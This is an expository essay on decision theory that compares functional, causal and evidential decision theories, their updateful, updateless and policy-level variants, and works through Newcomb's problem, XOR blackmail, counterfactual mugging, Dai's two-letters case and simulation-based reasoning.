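decision rule -----> prediction rule
      |                     |
      v                     v
  decision              prediction
      |                     |
      +-----> payoff <------+
```

The top arrow represents the predictor's knowledge of the agent, which makes what the predictor is disposed to forecast depend on what the agent is disposed to do. The diagram for Transparent Newcomb also needs an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she chooses.

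MacDermott and colleagues argue that an accurate prediction must depend on the agent's rule rather than her decision. Suppose the predictor filled the second box whenever it expected the agent to take only one box. An agent could then resolve to take both boxes if she saw that the second was full and only one if she saw that it was empty. Every forecast about her would be false, so nobody could predict her with 99% accuracy, and in the graph the prediction and the decision would each cause the other. The predictor can avoid both problems by forecasting how the agent's rule responds to a full box, since the rule includes that response even when the box she sees is empty.

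In the twin's dilemma, an intervention on the agent's rule can mean two things. Suppose the agent and her twin are programs compiled from the same source code. On a physical reading, the intervention changes the compiled program in one machine. This doesn't affect the other machine, so the agent's rule has no influence on her twin's. On the second reading, the source code compiles differently everywhere, so a change in the agent's rule changes her twin's too. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with arrows for this second kind of influence logical-causal. It is their counterpart to subjunctive dependence, and they concede that nobody yet knows how to establish its arrows either.

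### Six theories

The classification separates decision theories by how they treat the agent's choice and by whether they update on what the agent has observed. Evidential theories condition on the choice, causal theories intervene on it in a physical graph, and functional theories intervene on it in a logical-causal graph. Updateful theories, such as plain EDT and CDT, evaluate decisions given the observation, while updateless theories, such as standard FDT, evaluate whole rules without conditioning on it.

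| Theory | What the agent does with her choice | Conditions on the observation? | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the decision | Yes | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the decision, physical graph | Yes | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervenes on the decision, logical-causal graph | Yes | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
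| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the rule, physical graph | No | One box | One box | Defect |
| Standard FDT | Intervenes on the rule, logical-causal graph | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories take only one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, including the one that recognises only physical causes. So FDT's answer there comes from how it treats observations, not from logical dependence. Logical dependence does explain its answer against a twin, where updateless CDT defects. In a physical graph the agent's rule does not affect her twin's, and ignoring observations doesn't help when there are none. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same is true of any game in which each player makes a single choice without seeing anything first.

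To get the updateless answers, an agent has to both choose a rule and stop conditioning on what she sees. If she conditions on the second box being full, the best rule is one that takes both boxes when the second is full.

### The formula and its answers

Write D for the decision, R for the rule, U for utility and x for the observation. Both of these formulas use a logical-causal graph:

- Updateful FDT: choose the act d with the highest E[ U | do(D = d), observation = x ].
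- Standard FDT: choose the rule r with the highest E[ U | do(R = r) ].

(MacDermott and colleagues have standard FDT select a whole rule for simplicity. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation selects one output for the observation received, which gives the same answers in these problems.)

Updateful FDT uses the same formula as CDT but applies it to a different graph. An intervention on the decision can affect the prediction only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the prediction. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the rule to the decision, so intervening on the decision cuts it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing that arrow. The agent's decision to take one box then makes her rule a one-boxing rule, which in turn affects the prediction.

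In Newcomb's problem and the twin's dilemma, the agent has nothing to observe, so she makes the same comparisons as a standard FDT agent. She takes one box in the first and cooperates in the second. In transparent Newcomb, she sees the million and conditions on it, so she treats it as there whichever choice she makes. She compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, and takes both.

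The classification does not cover Parfit's hitchhiker or counterfactual mugging, but the formula settles them in the same way. Once the agent has conditioned on reaching the city, or on the coin landing tails, paying only loses her money, so she refuses in both cases.

### For and against

Updateful FDT is attractive because its agent never takes an option when her evidence makes her certain that another pays more. A standard FDT agent does this whenever she leaves the $1,000 beside a box she can see is full. Updateful FDT also lets the agent learn in the ordinary way, but she still treats an accurate prediction as varying with her choice until she knows what the prediction was.

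That last condition makes the position harder to hold than it looks. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that the opaque box in Newcomb's problem has no back, and that a friend standing behind it can see what is inside but can't signal. An updateful FDT agent takes one box only because her friend is silent. She knows that if he could call out "full" or "empty", she would take both boxes whichever he said.

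The agent would also pay almost $979,000 to stop the friend from telling her something true and relevant. If the predictor knows that the friend will speak, he can foresee that she will take both boxes whatever she hears, and her expected winnings fall from $990,000 to $11,000. EDT has the same defect. CDT doesn't in this case, because a CDT agent takes both boxes and expects $11,000 whether or not anybody speaks.

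The loss from updating is clearest in the transparent Newcomb problem. An updateful FDT agent can expect only $11,000 there, the same as a follower of EDT or CDT, while a standard FDT agent can expect $990,010. If she knew about the problem in advance, she would pay as much as they would for a device that forced her to leave the $1,000. She would also pay to bind herself to reward the driver or to hand Omega the $100 on tails. She could get the same benefit without a device by acting as though she were already bound, but then she would be ignoring what she observed and no longer following updateful FDT.

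A defender of the updating agent can borrow the causal theorist's reply that binding oneself and choosing are separate questions, each with its own right answer, but the reply fits her position less well. If she takes one box in Newcomb's problem because people who do so get rich, she has the same reason to leave the $1,000 when the boxes are clear. She needs a different reason for one-boxing, perhaps that she should treat her choice as bearing only on what is still uncertain. That principle is coherent, but it is not the argument from utility, on which Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case.

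### Two relatives

MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier updateful version of FDT, but timeless decision theory, which also conditions on what the agent knows, looks very much like one. In a problem that Yudkowsky prefers to the smoking lesion, most people who chew gum have a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people without it. An agent who follows timeless decision theory chews. An updateful FDT agent also chews, because no arrow runs from her decision to the gene, while a plain EDT agent abstains to avoid learning that she probably has it.

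One of Yudkowsky's arguments for timeless decision theory is that, for a large class of problems, an EDT or CDT agent who could rewrite herself would choose to imitate a timeless agent. Updateful FDT does badly by this standard, because an agent who followed it and expected to face the transparent boxes would choose to imitate a standard FDT agent.

The only similar work that MacDermott and colleagues mention is by Spohn, who regards himself as a causal decision theorist. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that causal theorists should take one box. An ordinary decision model represents the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Spohn adds a "reflexive" model in which that whole decision situation is a cause of the agent's act. The predictor can then respond to the decision situation that causes the act, and every arrow in the model is an ordinary causal one. In a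 related paper on dependency equilibria, Spohn extends the argument to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Spohn also defends drinking the toxin in the toxin puzzle, where someone rewards the agent for intending overnight to drink a mildly poisonous liquid the next day, whether or not she then drinks it. An updateful FDT agent who had already seen the money in her bank account would not drink it. Spohn's theory and updateful FDT therefore agree about Newcomb's problem, but Spohn's is more supportive of carrying out a plan after the agent has received the reward for it.

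### XOR blackmail

Updateful FDT and plain EDT give the same answer to every problem in the table above. They also agree that one should refuse the driver and refuse Omega. Updateful FDT needs a graph that is harder to draw, so to justify the extra work it has to do better than EDT on some other problem. The gum problem is one example, but, like the smoking lesion, it is open to the tickle defence. MacDermott and colleagues cite XOR blackmail, where they say the two theories "intuitively disagree". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain why Newcomb's problem can't provide this kind of test. They think Lewis was right to accuse EDT of managing the news, but wrong to base the charge on Newcomb's problem, since theories such as FDT take one box there too.

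An early form of the blackmail appeared in Soares and Fallenstein, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), where a program that trades shares fears a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. In the termite version, the infallible predictor's letter asking for $1,000 arrives only if exactly one of "you have termites" and "you will pay" is true. Say that the chance of termites is 1%. Two kinds of agent then face four possibilities:

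| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

A standard FDT agent compares the two rows and refuses. Her choice decides which letters can arrive, a way of thinking summed up in the title of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). Updateless EDT and updateless CDT also compare the rows, and also refuse. (Soares and Levinstein put the saving at $1,000 instead of $990, because they charge the payer $1,000 even when she has termites. No letter reaches her then, so she keeps the money.)

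An EDT agent who has received the letter compares only the two cases in which she gets it. In one she pays and loses $1,000, and in the other she refuses and loses $1,000,000, so she chooses to pay. She therefore gets the letter 99% of the time.

Once a CDT agent has read the letter, she assigns some probability q to having termites, and nothing she does will change it. The expected cost is q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she pays and q × $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she refuses.

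MacDermott and colleagues give no calculation for updateful FDT, so the one below is an independent check of their claim. Under the formula, the agent intervenes on her decision and conditions on the letter, and the answer depends on which she does first.

Suppose she intervenes first and then conditions on having the letter. If she sets her decision to "pay", her rule becomes a paying rule, the predictor foresees this, and the letter can arrive only if there are no termites. Given the letter, the chance of termites is then zero, and she expects to lose $1,000. If she sets her decision to "refuse", the letter can arrive only if there are termites, so given the letter the chance of termites is one, and she expects to lose $1,000,000. She therefore pays, based on the same two figures as the EDT agent. She still pays if the predictor is fallible. If he is right 99% of the time, she expects to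 lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing.

Now suppose she conditions first. She reads the letter and arrives at some probability q of termites, which depends on how likely she thought she was to pay. When she then intervenes on her decision, q doesn't change, because no arrow runs from her decision to the termites. With the letter also held fixed, she makes the same comparison as the CDT agent. Paying is worse by $1,000, so she refuses, as MacDermott and colleagues say she should.

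In CDT the order doesn't matter, because an agent can't already have seen a physical effect of an act she hasn't yet performed. In a logical-causal graph, however, she can see an effect of her decision before she makes it. She has the letter before she decides, even though it depends on the prediction, which depends on her rule, which depends on her decision.

The usual reading of the notation favours intervening first, which yields a new probability distribution over all the variables, and then conditioning within that distribution. The reversed arrow also favours this order. Because it runs from the decision to the rule, the graph contains a loop: the decision affects the rule, the rule affects the prediction, the prediction affects the letter, and the letter affects the decision. MacDermott and colleagues take care to avoid such loops elsewhere. Until the intervention breaks the loop by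 cutting the arrow from the letter to the decision, the graph does not define a distribution on which the agent could condition. So on the most natural reading of their definition, updateful FDT pays the blackmailer, and the claimed disagreement with EDT disappears.

One could instead stipulate that the agent conditions first. But to hold the letter fixed while varying her decision, she must then imagine a world in which she has termites, receives the letter and pays, or one in which she has no termites, receives the letter and refuses. An infallible predictor would not have sent the letter in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for imagining in this way that a perfect predictor errs at the moment of choice. An updateful FDT agent who conditions first does the same whenever she has already seen a result of the prediction.

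There is also a way to intervene without imagining any mistake. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes an intervention that keeps everything the agent has observed from one in which she first forgets whatever lies downstream of her choice. The post favours forgetting, because an agent who forgets that she has reached the city will pay the driver. If the blackmailed agent forgets the letter, the chance of termites returns to 1%, and she refuses. But if she forgets the million in transparent Newcomb, she leaves the $1,000 behind, which is the very choice that updateful FDT was supposed to avoid. Applying each procedure to the four problems in which the agent sees something first gives:

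| Procedure | Transparent Newcomb | Parfit's hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene, then condition | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Condition, then intervene with the observation held in place | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Forget what depends on the choice, then intervene | One box | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the middle row matches everything MacDermott and colleagues claim for updateful FDT. The bottom row matches standard FDT except in counterfactual mugging. No arrow runs from the agent's choice to the coin, so she has no reason to forget that it landed tails, and she keeps her $100. In *Operationalizing FDT*, the agent also refuses to pay when a mathematical fact replaces the coin, unless she has a separate policy of honouring commitments she would have made before she knew the fact.

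## A version that chooses a whole policy

A standard FDT agent decides one case at a time, even though she doesn't condition on what she observes. If she sees a full box, she sets F(full), her decision function's output for that observation, and forms beliefs about F(empty) rather than setting it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a formulation in which the agent compares policies and so sets all her outputs at once. They add that this makes a difference in some dilemmas with several agents, but not in any of the dilemmas in their paper.

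Writing F for the whole function and f for a policy, the two versions are:

- Standard FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[ V | do(F(x) = a) ], and do it.
- Policy-level FDT: choose the policy f with the highest E[ V | do(F = f) ], and then do f(x).

In policy-level FDT, the agent chooses a policy without using the observation x. She then takes the action that the policy assigns to x.

### Two copies and two letters

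Choosing a whole policy repairs a flaw that Wei Dai found in his own updateless decision theory (UDT). In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a program that receives an input looks for the best output for that input. Dai had assumed that doing this for every input would produce the best overall plan. In February 2010 he described a case where it doesn't.

Omega copies an agent, then shows one copy the label "1" and the other the label "2". Each copy must choose the letter A or B without communicating. If they choose different letters, each gets $10; otherwise, they get nothing.

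Suppose the copy who sees "1" asks what choosing A would imply about F(2). If it implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B, and both letters are worth nothing. If it implies that the other copy chooses B, both letters are worth $10, so she may as well choose A. But the other copy runs the same code, finds the same tie and also chooses A, so they get nothing even if they know that they think alike.

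In FDT's graph no arrow connects F(1) with F(2), so the agent sets one output and keeps whatever beliefs she had about the other. If she thinks the other output is equally likely to be either letter, each choice is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5. If she breaks the tie alphabetically, so does her copy, and they get nothing. If each tosses a coin, they succeed half the time.

Dai's repair was to have the program compare complete policies:

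| Letter on seeing "1" | Letter on seeing "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

There is still a tie, but it is now harmless because both copies break it by the same rule. They choose the same row, and each then reads her own letter from it. The repaired theory is called UDT 1.1, and the original is now called UDT 1.0.

Policy-level FDT is close to UDT 1.1, but Dai doesn't share FDT's approach to counterfactuals. In the forum thread *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, Soares explained that Dai rejects the emphasis on causal-style graphs and hopes instead to condition on the agent's output, using probabilities that cover uncertain logical facts. Soares recalled this as one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

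### Choosing a policy and not updating

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presented policy selection as one of two recent insights into decision theory, along with logical counterfactuals. Soares later wrote in the forum thread that he and others had given policy selection too much credit, and that much of what it seemed to achieve comes from not updating on observations. For example, an FDT agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer chooses only one output, but she still takes into account the worlds where nobody blackmails her.

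An agent can make either change without the other, which gives four combinations. All four agents in this table intervene on their decision function and recognise logical dependence:

| What the agent sets | Does she condition on her observation? | Two letters | Transparent Newcomb | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Yes | May fail | Two boxes | Refuses |
| One output (standard FDT) | No | May fail | One box | Pays |
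| Whole policy | Yes | Succeeds | Two boxes | Refuses |
| Whole policy (policy-level FDT) | No | Succeeds | One box | Pays |

Whether an agent succeeds in the letters problem depends only on whether she sets a whole policy. If she learns that she is "1", she still knows that there is a copy labelled "2", so conditioning on her label does not hurt her. In the other two problems, her success depends only on whether she conditions on what she has learned, regardless of how many outputs she sets.

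Some problems call for both changes. *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified updateless theory, works through one that it credits to a forum member called Psy-Kosh. Omega puts a million people with the same goals in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to answer "heads" or "tails". If it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, picked at random. The outcome is wonderful if everyone who is asked gives the answer that matches the coin. Otherwise Omega destroys the world.

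If n of the million would answer "tails", the chance of a good outcome is 999/1,000 × n/1,000,000, except when n is zero, where the chance is 1/1,000. The best policy is therefore for everybody to answer "tails", which succeeds 99.9% of the time.

Someone who updates on having been asked will disagree. She was certain to be asked if the coin landed heads and had a one-in-a-million chance of being asked if it landed tails, so she now thinks the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it landed heads. Even if she chooses a policy for everybody, she picks "heads", and people who reason like her save the world one time in 1,000. An agent who doesn't update but sets only one output can also answer "heads". She calculates that this is the better answer if she thinks there is more than about one chance in 1,000 that all the others would give it. An agent who sets the whole policy and doesn't update answers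 "tails" whatever she expected the others to answer.

### Why the standard puzzles don't separate the two versions

Newcomb's problem gives the agent nothing to observe, so a policy is a single output. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for money only on tails and predicts only F(tails). A policy may also specify an output for heads, but that output doesn't affect the payoff, so both versions pay.

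In transparent Newcomb, both entries affect the payoff, but the best choice for each doesn't depend on the other. It is best to leave the $1,000 when the other box is full and to take it when the other box is empty. An agent can therefore choose each entry separately and still arrive at the best policy.

The two versions can lead to different choices only when the best output for one observation depends on the output for another. An agent who sets outputs one at a time, with correct beliefs about the rest, ends up with a policy that no single change would improve, but that may not be the best policy. Suppose each copy gets $100 if "1" chooses B and "2" chooses A, but still only $10 if "1" chooses A and "2" chooses B. An agent who is sure that "2" chooses B will choose A on seeing "1", and one who is sure that "1" chooses A will choose B on seeing "2". Both beliefs are true, and each copy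 gets $10 instead of $100.

This can happen with a single agent. One participant in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* called the paper's equation a downgrade from UDT 1.1 and objected to the footnote's reference to several agents. Soares replied that every case he knew of that needed the repair involved some coordination between agents. Others offered cases without such coordination. In one, an agent wakes with amnesia on two consecutive days, in a red room and then a blue one, and wins $100 if she presses a different button each day. In another, she wakes only once, and a predictor works out which button she would have pressed in a room of the other colour. She wins if the two buttons differ.

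A third example uses numbers. The agent will learn whether some variable is 0 or 1 and will then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor who knows her code, but not the variable, estimates p0, her chance of taking action 1 if the variable is 0, and p1, her chance of taking it if the variable is 1. Her utility is

p0 − 100 × (p0 − p1)²

The policy of always taking action 1 gives her 1. But if she expects to take action 0 when the variable is 1, then taking action 1 when it is 0 gives her 1 − 100 = −99, so she takes action 0 there as well and gets nothing. (This depends on her not randomising. If she can, her best p0 is always half a percentage point above p1, up to the limit of 1, so the only pair in which each is best given the other is p0 = p1 = 1.)

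The footnote also covers these cases if the predictor, or the agent's amnesiac self tomorrow, counts as another agent. Whether we call them agents makes little difference, since the repair matters whenever a payoff depends jointly on what the agent does after different observations.

### Does FDT endorse itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares hold it against CDT that a CDT agent would choose to stop following it. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, another forum post, makes the same complaint about FDT. In its example, somebody clones a deterministic agent and has her play a prisoner's dilemma against the clone. One player, chosen at random, is the "guard" and the other is the "inmate". Each learns her own role, and the guard always gets one point more than an inmate would in the same position:

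| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

Because the players observe different things, F(guard) and F(inmate) are different variables, and neither depends on the other. According to the post, an FDT agent who learns that she is the guard sets F(guard) without changing the inmate's choice. She gains 2 points by defecting if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects, so she defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and they average −0.5. Players who always cooperate would average 3.5, so an agent who expected the game would want to adopt that policy instead of FDT.

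The post points out that fixing F(guard) changes nothing about F(inmate), even if the guard and the inmate think alike. A function can consistently give one output for guards and another for inmates. Even if both outputs come from some deeper computation, FDT intervenes on F(guard) itself, and Pearl's operator cuts the arrows leading into whatever it sets.

The commenter Menotim pointed to Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote and argued that an FDT agent that chooses policies avoids the problem, just as UDT 1.1 does. The post's author agreed and added a note limiting the post's argument to the formulation of FDT in the paper.

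The arithmetic supports Menotim's claim about policy-level FDT. Before the agent learns her role, she is equally likely to be the guard or the inmate. Always cooperating has an expected value of (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5, always defecting has −0.5, and cooperating in only one role has 0.5, so she always cooperates.

But standard FDT cooperates here too, if one takes its equation literally. The equation doesn't condition on the observation. An agent who has learned that she is the guard still gives equal weight to the worlds in which she is the inmate, and in those worlds F(guard) governs what her twin does to her. Her expected payoffs are:

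| | If F(inmate) is "cooperate" | If F(inmate) is "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Set F(guard) to "cooperate" | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Set F(guard) to "defect" | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 |

Cooperating is better in both columns, and the same holds when she sets F(inmate). The post assumes that FDT is updateless, but its defecting guard counts only the guard's payoffs, which amounts to updating on her role.

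Choosing a policy also doesn't help an agent who updates. Once she knows that she is the guard, she prefers the policy "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate", which is worth 6 to her. The inmate prefers the reverse, which is worth 5 to her. Each follows the part of her preferred policy that applies to her, so both defect. In this game, the players avoid that outcome by setting aside their knowledge of their roles.

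The post's conclusion still holds if we replace its example with Dai's letters. An agent who expected that game and broke ties alphabetically would want to bind herself to "A on 1, B on 2", because standard FDT could leave her with nothing. So an agent who follows the paper's version of FDT doesn't always endorse it. A policy-level agent would follow the best policy anyway, so she has no reason to bind herself, provided that when she acts she judges policies by the same probabilities she would have used when binding herself.

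### What it costs

Choosing a whole policy takes more computation than choosing an act, because k possible acts and n possible observations give k^n policies. With two acts, two observations give four policies and 20 observations give 1,048,576. An agent who receives ten yes-or-no signals before acting might see any of 1,024 sequences, so with two acts she has 2^1,024 policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. A standard FDT agent compares only the two acts, although she needs beliefs about her other outputs. Sometimes the structure of a problem reduces the work. Psy-Kosh's million people have 2^1,000,000 policies between them, but the chance of success depends only on how many would answer "tails", which leaves about a million cases to check.

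Ties between policies can also be a problem. Two copies of one program break ties in the same way, but different people may not. *SUDT* acknowledges that when several policies are equally good and people can't talk, it may be unclear which they should follow.

The agent also needs a prior, the probabilities she uses to judge policies, and she can't correct it in the usual way by updating on what she sees later. In counterfactual mugging, if p is the prior probability of heads, paying is worth p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100, which is positive when p is above about 0.0099. If two agents both see tails and believe everything Omega tells them about its procedure, one who started with p at 0.5 will pay and one who started with p at 0.001 will refuse. The puzzle sets the prior by stipulating a fair coin. Outside puzzles, the agent has to decide whether to judge from just before the toss, from before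 she had heard of Omega, or from before she had learned anything at all, and policy-level FDT has no rule for choosing. Standard FDT has the same gap, because it doesn't update either.

She also needs a standpoint for her values. One commenter on *SUDT* observed that if a UDT agent is copied, both copies give copy 1 the same weight relative to copy 2, whereas each copy of an ordinary selfish person would care more about herself. If a selfish guard is told that cooperation was the best policy before the roles were assigned, she can answer that she now knows which player she is, and that this player will lose at least two points by cooperating.

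## Versions that do without logical counterfactuals

An FDT agent, whether she sets one output or a whole policy, has to suppose that her decision function returns something it doesn't in fact return, which is mathematically false. Several proposals aim to reach FDT's answers without this step, though each needs something else in its place. An agent might instead imagine running a different function, treat her own policy as ordinary evidence, wonder whether she is the predictor's simulation of her, or hold a belief that leaves open what she will do.

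### Swapping the function

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant called FDT′. The agent has a list of candidate decision functions. For each function f on the list, she imagines running f in place of her actual function d and estimates how well she would do. She then acts as the best candidate would. Her actual function d is the procedure that searches the list, so d isn't on the list. Imagining this doesn't seem to require supposing anything impossible, since a person could have made her decisions by some other method.

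The predictor studied d, the agent's actual decision function. If the agent replaces d with another function f but leaves every forecast of d unchanged, she gets the same answers as causal decision theory (CDT). She takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and in the prisoner's dilemma she defects against a twin who also runs d. In counterfactual mugging, she refuses to pay, because switching to a function that pays would cost her $100 on tails without changing Omega's forecast.

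To get FDT's answers, she would also have to change the forecasts of d, which brings back the impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the variant for this reason.

One could try to repair FDT-prime by moving the swap to before the predictor examines the agent. The predictor would then examine an agent running f and forecast f's output, and no mathematical truth would have to be false. This repair amounts to updateless CDT.

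### Updateless CDT

An updateless CDT agent chooses the rule r with the highest E[U | do(R = r)], where R is her decision rule and every arrow in the graph stands for a physical influence. MacDermott and colleagues note that philosophers have often discussed this theory under names such as "policy-CDT".

In Newcomb's problem, setting the agent's rule R to "one box" changes what the predictor finds when he studies her, so she takes one box. In counterfactual mugging, setting R to "pay on tails" changes Omega's prediction but not the coin flip, so she pays.

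She defects against her twin, and the graphs show why:

```
Physical graph (updateless CDT)

            source code
            /         \
           v           v
    agent's rule    twin's rule
           |           |
           v           v
    agent's act     twin's act

Logical-causal graph (FDT)

    agent's rule --> twin's rule
           |              |
           v              v
    agent's act      twin's act
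```

In the physical graph, one source code produced both rules, and neither rule influences the other. Intervening on the agent's rule cuts the arrow from the source code to that rule and leaves the twin's rule unchanged, so defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating. The lower graph has an arrow between the two rules, and an agent who uses that graph cooperates.

A predictor can produce the same graph as the twin. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a predictor who bases his forecast on the agent's genes. Binding herself to one box at any time after her birth would not affect the forecast. Her genes play the part of the source code, with one arrow to her rule and another to the prediction. An updateless CDT agent who imagines intervening on her rule as an adult therefore takes both boxes. She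 takes one only if she imagines intervening on her genes before her birth. The theory doesn't specify how far back she should go.

In return, she needs no obscure information. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could build her graph by assigning decision rules to agents at random and recording what each agent gets.

### Updateless EDT

The agent cooperates with her twin if she conditions on her rule instead of intervening on it. In updateless EDT, she chooses the rule r with the highest E[ U | R = r ]. If she learned that her rule was cooperative, she would infer that the source code produces cooperators, and so that her twin is one too. She can make this inference because conditioning keeps the arrow from the source code to her rule, which an intervention would cut. On either graph, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

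She also takes one box, whether the predictor examined her mind or her genes, as long as he is equally accurate either way. In counterfactual mugging, her rule is evidence about Omega's forecast but not about the coin, so she pays.

Updateless EDT matches FDT in all three puzzles and needs only ordinary probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. They think the two theories differ only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

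In the usual version of the smoking lesion, the agent observes nothing before she chooses. Her rule is therefore just an act, so being updateless changes nothing, and she refrains from smoking as a plain EDT agent does. Let s be the chance of a lesion among agents whose rule is to smoke, and n the chance among agents whose rule is to refrain. By smoking she gains $1,000 and, in expectation, loses (s − n) × $980,000. She therefore refrains whenever s exceeds n by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, so even a very weak correlation is enough to stop her.

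How much this matters depends on how the lesion makes people smoke. Suppose it gives them an urge they can feel. A rule then specifies whether to smoke when the urge is present and whether to smoke when it is absent. If the lesion affects the urge but not the rule, the agent learns nothing about her health from her rule, and the best rule is to smoke when she feels the urge. This is an updateless form of the tickle defence. She refrains only if the lesion affects which rule she follows.

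The forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to construct a sound case of this kind. Its author was inclined to think that every example that seems to call for causal reasoning has a better solution from the right updateless standpoint. The post offers a version of the smoking lesion that CDT gets right and updateless EDT gets wrong. Its agents act on a utility function they don't know, so they can't use the tickle defence. A critic replied that one can also use such ignorance to build a case against CDT, and the author admitted to having no example free of obviously bad agent design. The claim that updateless EDT is an adequate substitute therefore still stands, but only if we set aside agents who don't know their own utility function.

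Another difficulty, unrelated to lesions, is that an agent can't condition on an event to which she assigns zero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who is certain she will take both boxes can't evaluate taking one, so she takes both. They credit Spohn (1977) with the general point that extreme prior beliefs can lead an EDT agent to do anything. An updateless EDT agent has the same problem with rules, so she must remain slightly unsure which rule she follows, even if she can work it out.

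Yudkowsky and Soares also sketch an evidential form of FDT in a footnote. With F(x) again standing for the output of the agent's decision function on observation x, the rule is:

Evidential FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[ V | F(x) = a ].

An updateless EDT agent conditions on a fact about herself, the rule she follows, while an evidential FDT agent conditions on a mathematical statement about what a function returns. The evidential FDT agent needs no graph of logical dependence, and if the probabilities were what the theory's supporters hope, she would take one box, cooperate with her twin and pay Omega. However, all but one of the statements "F(x) = a" are false, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that probabilities conditional on false mathematical statements have no formal definition. This version needs those probabilities, so it doesn't yet do without logical counterfactuals.

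### Not knowing whether one is the simulation

A CDT agent can take one box for a purely causal reason if she isn't sure who she is. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal suggested versions of this argument in the mid-2000s. Suppose that the predictor makes her forecast by running a simulation of the agent, and that the simulation can't tell that it is one. The agent facing the boxes may then be the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. With even odds, one-boxing is better by

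0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

For this CDT agent, one-boxing is better whenever her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. Cooper and colleagues contrast her reasoning with that of an FDT agent, who thinks her choice controls both her act and the prediction. The CDT agent thinks she controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

The same reasoning gives FDT's answer to counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega simulates the agent only when the coin lands heads, and shows the simulation a coin that has landed tails. An agent who sees tails is then equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying gains the real agent $10,000 if the payer is the simulation and costs her $100 if the payer is real, so it is worth $4,950 on average. If Omega runs the simulation however the coin lands, there are three equally likely positions: simulated on heads, simulated on tails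 and real on tails. Paying is then worth a third of $9,900, or $3,300, on average.

An agent may be unsure which twin she is, even though neither twin is a simulation. Cooper and colleagues call the twins Dorothea and Theodora. If the agent cares only about Dorothea's winnings, cooperating lowers them by $1,000 if she is Dorothea and raises them by $1,000,000 if she is Theodora. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either twin, she cooperates, with the same expected advantage of $499,500.

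The argument depends on what the agent cares about. A simulation that cares only about itself has no reason to make the real agent rich, particularly if the predictor will switch it off as soon as it has chosen. So a selfish agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated counts only the case in which she is real, and prefers taking both boxes by an expected $500. Players in the twin's dilemma are normally selfish in the same way. A player who might be Theodora wants Theodora's winnings if she is Theodora, so she defects.

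### When this recovers the best policy

In these examples the predictor or the twin behaves just like the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the method works more generally. They call any part of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy a "dependant" and describe each one with a function F. If the agent does something with probability p, the dependant does the corresponding thing with probability F(p). For an exact copy, F(p) = p. A predictor who is right 75% of the time fills the box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the agent's probability of taking one box.

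The agent also needs a way to divide her credence among the positions she might occupy. "Generalised thirding" makes her credence in a position proportional to the expected number of copies of her in it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that when every dependant is an exact copy, a CDT agent with these credences can always settle on the policy that is best beforehand in the evidential sense, meaning the one with the highest expected utility conditional on her following it.

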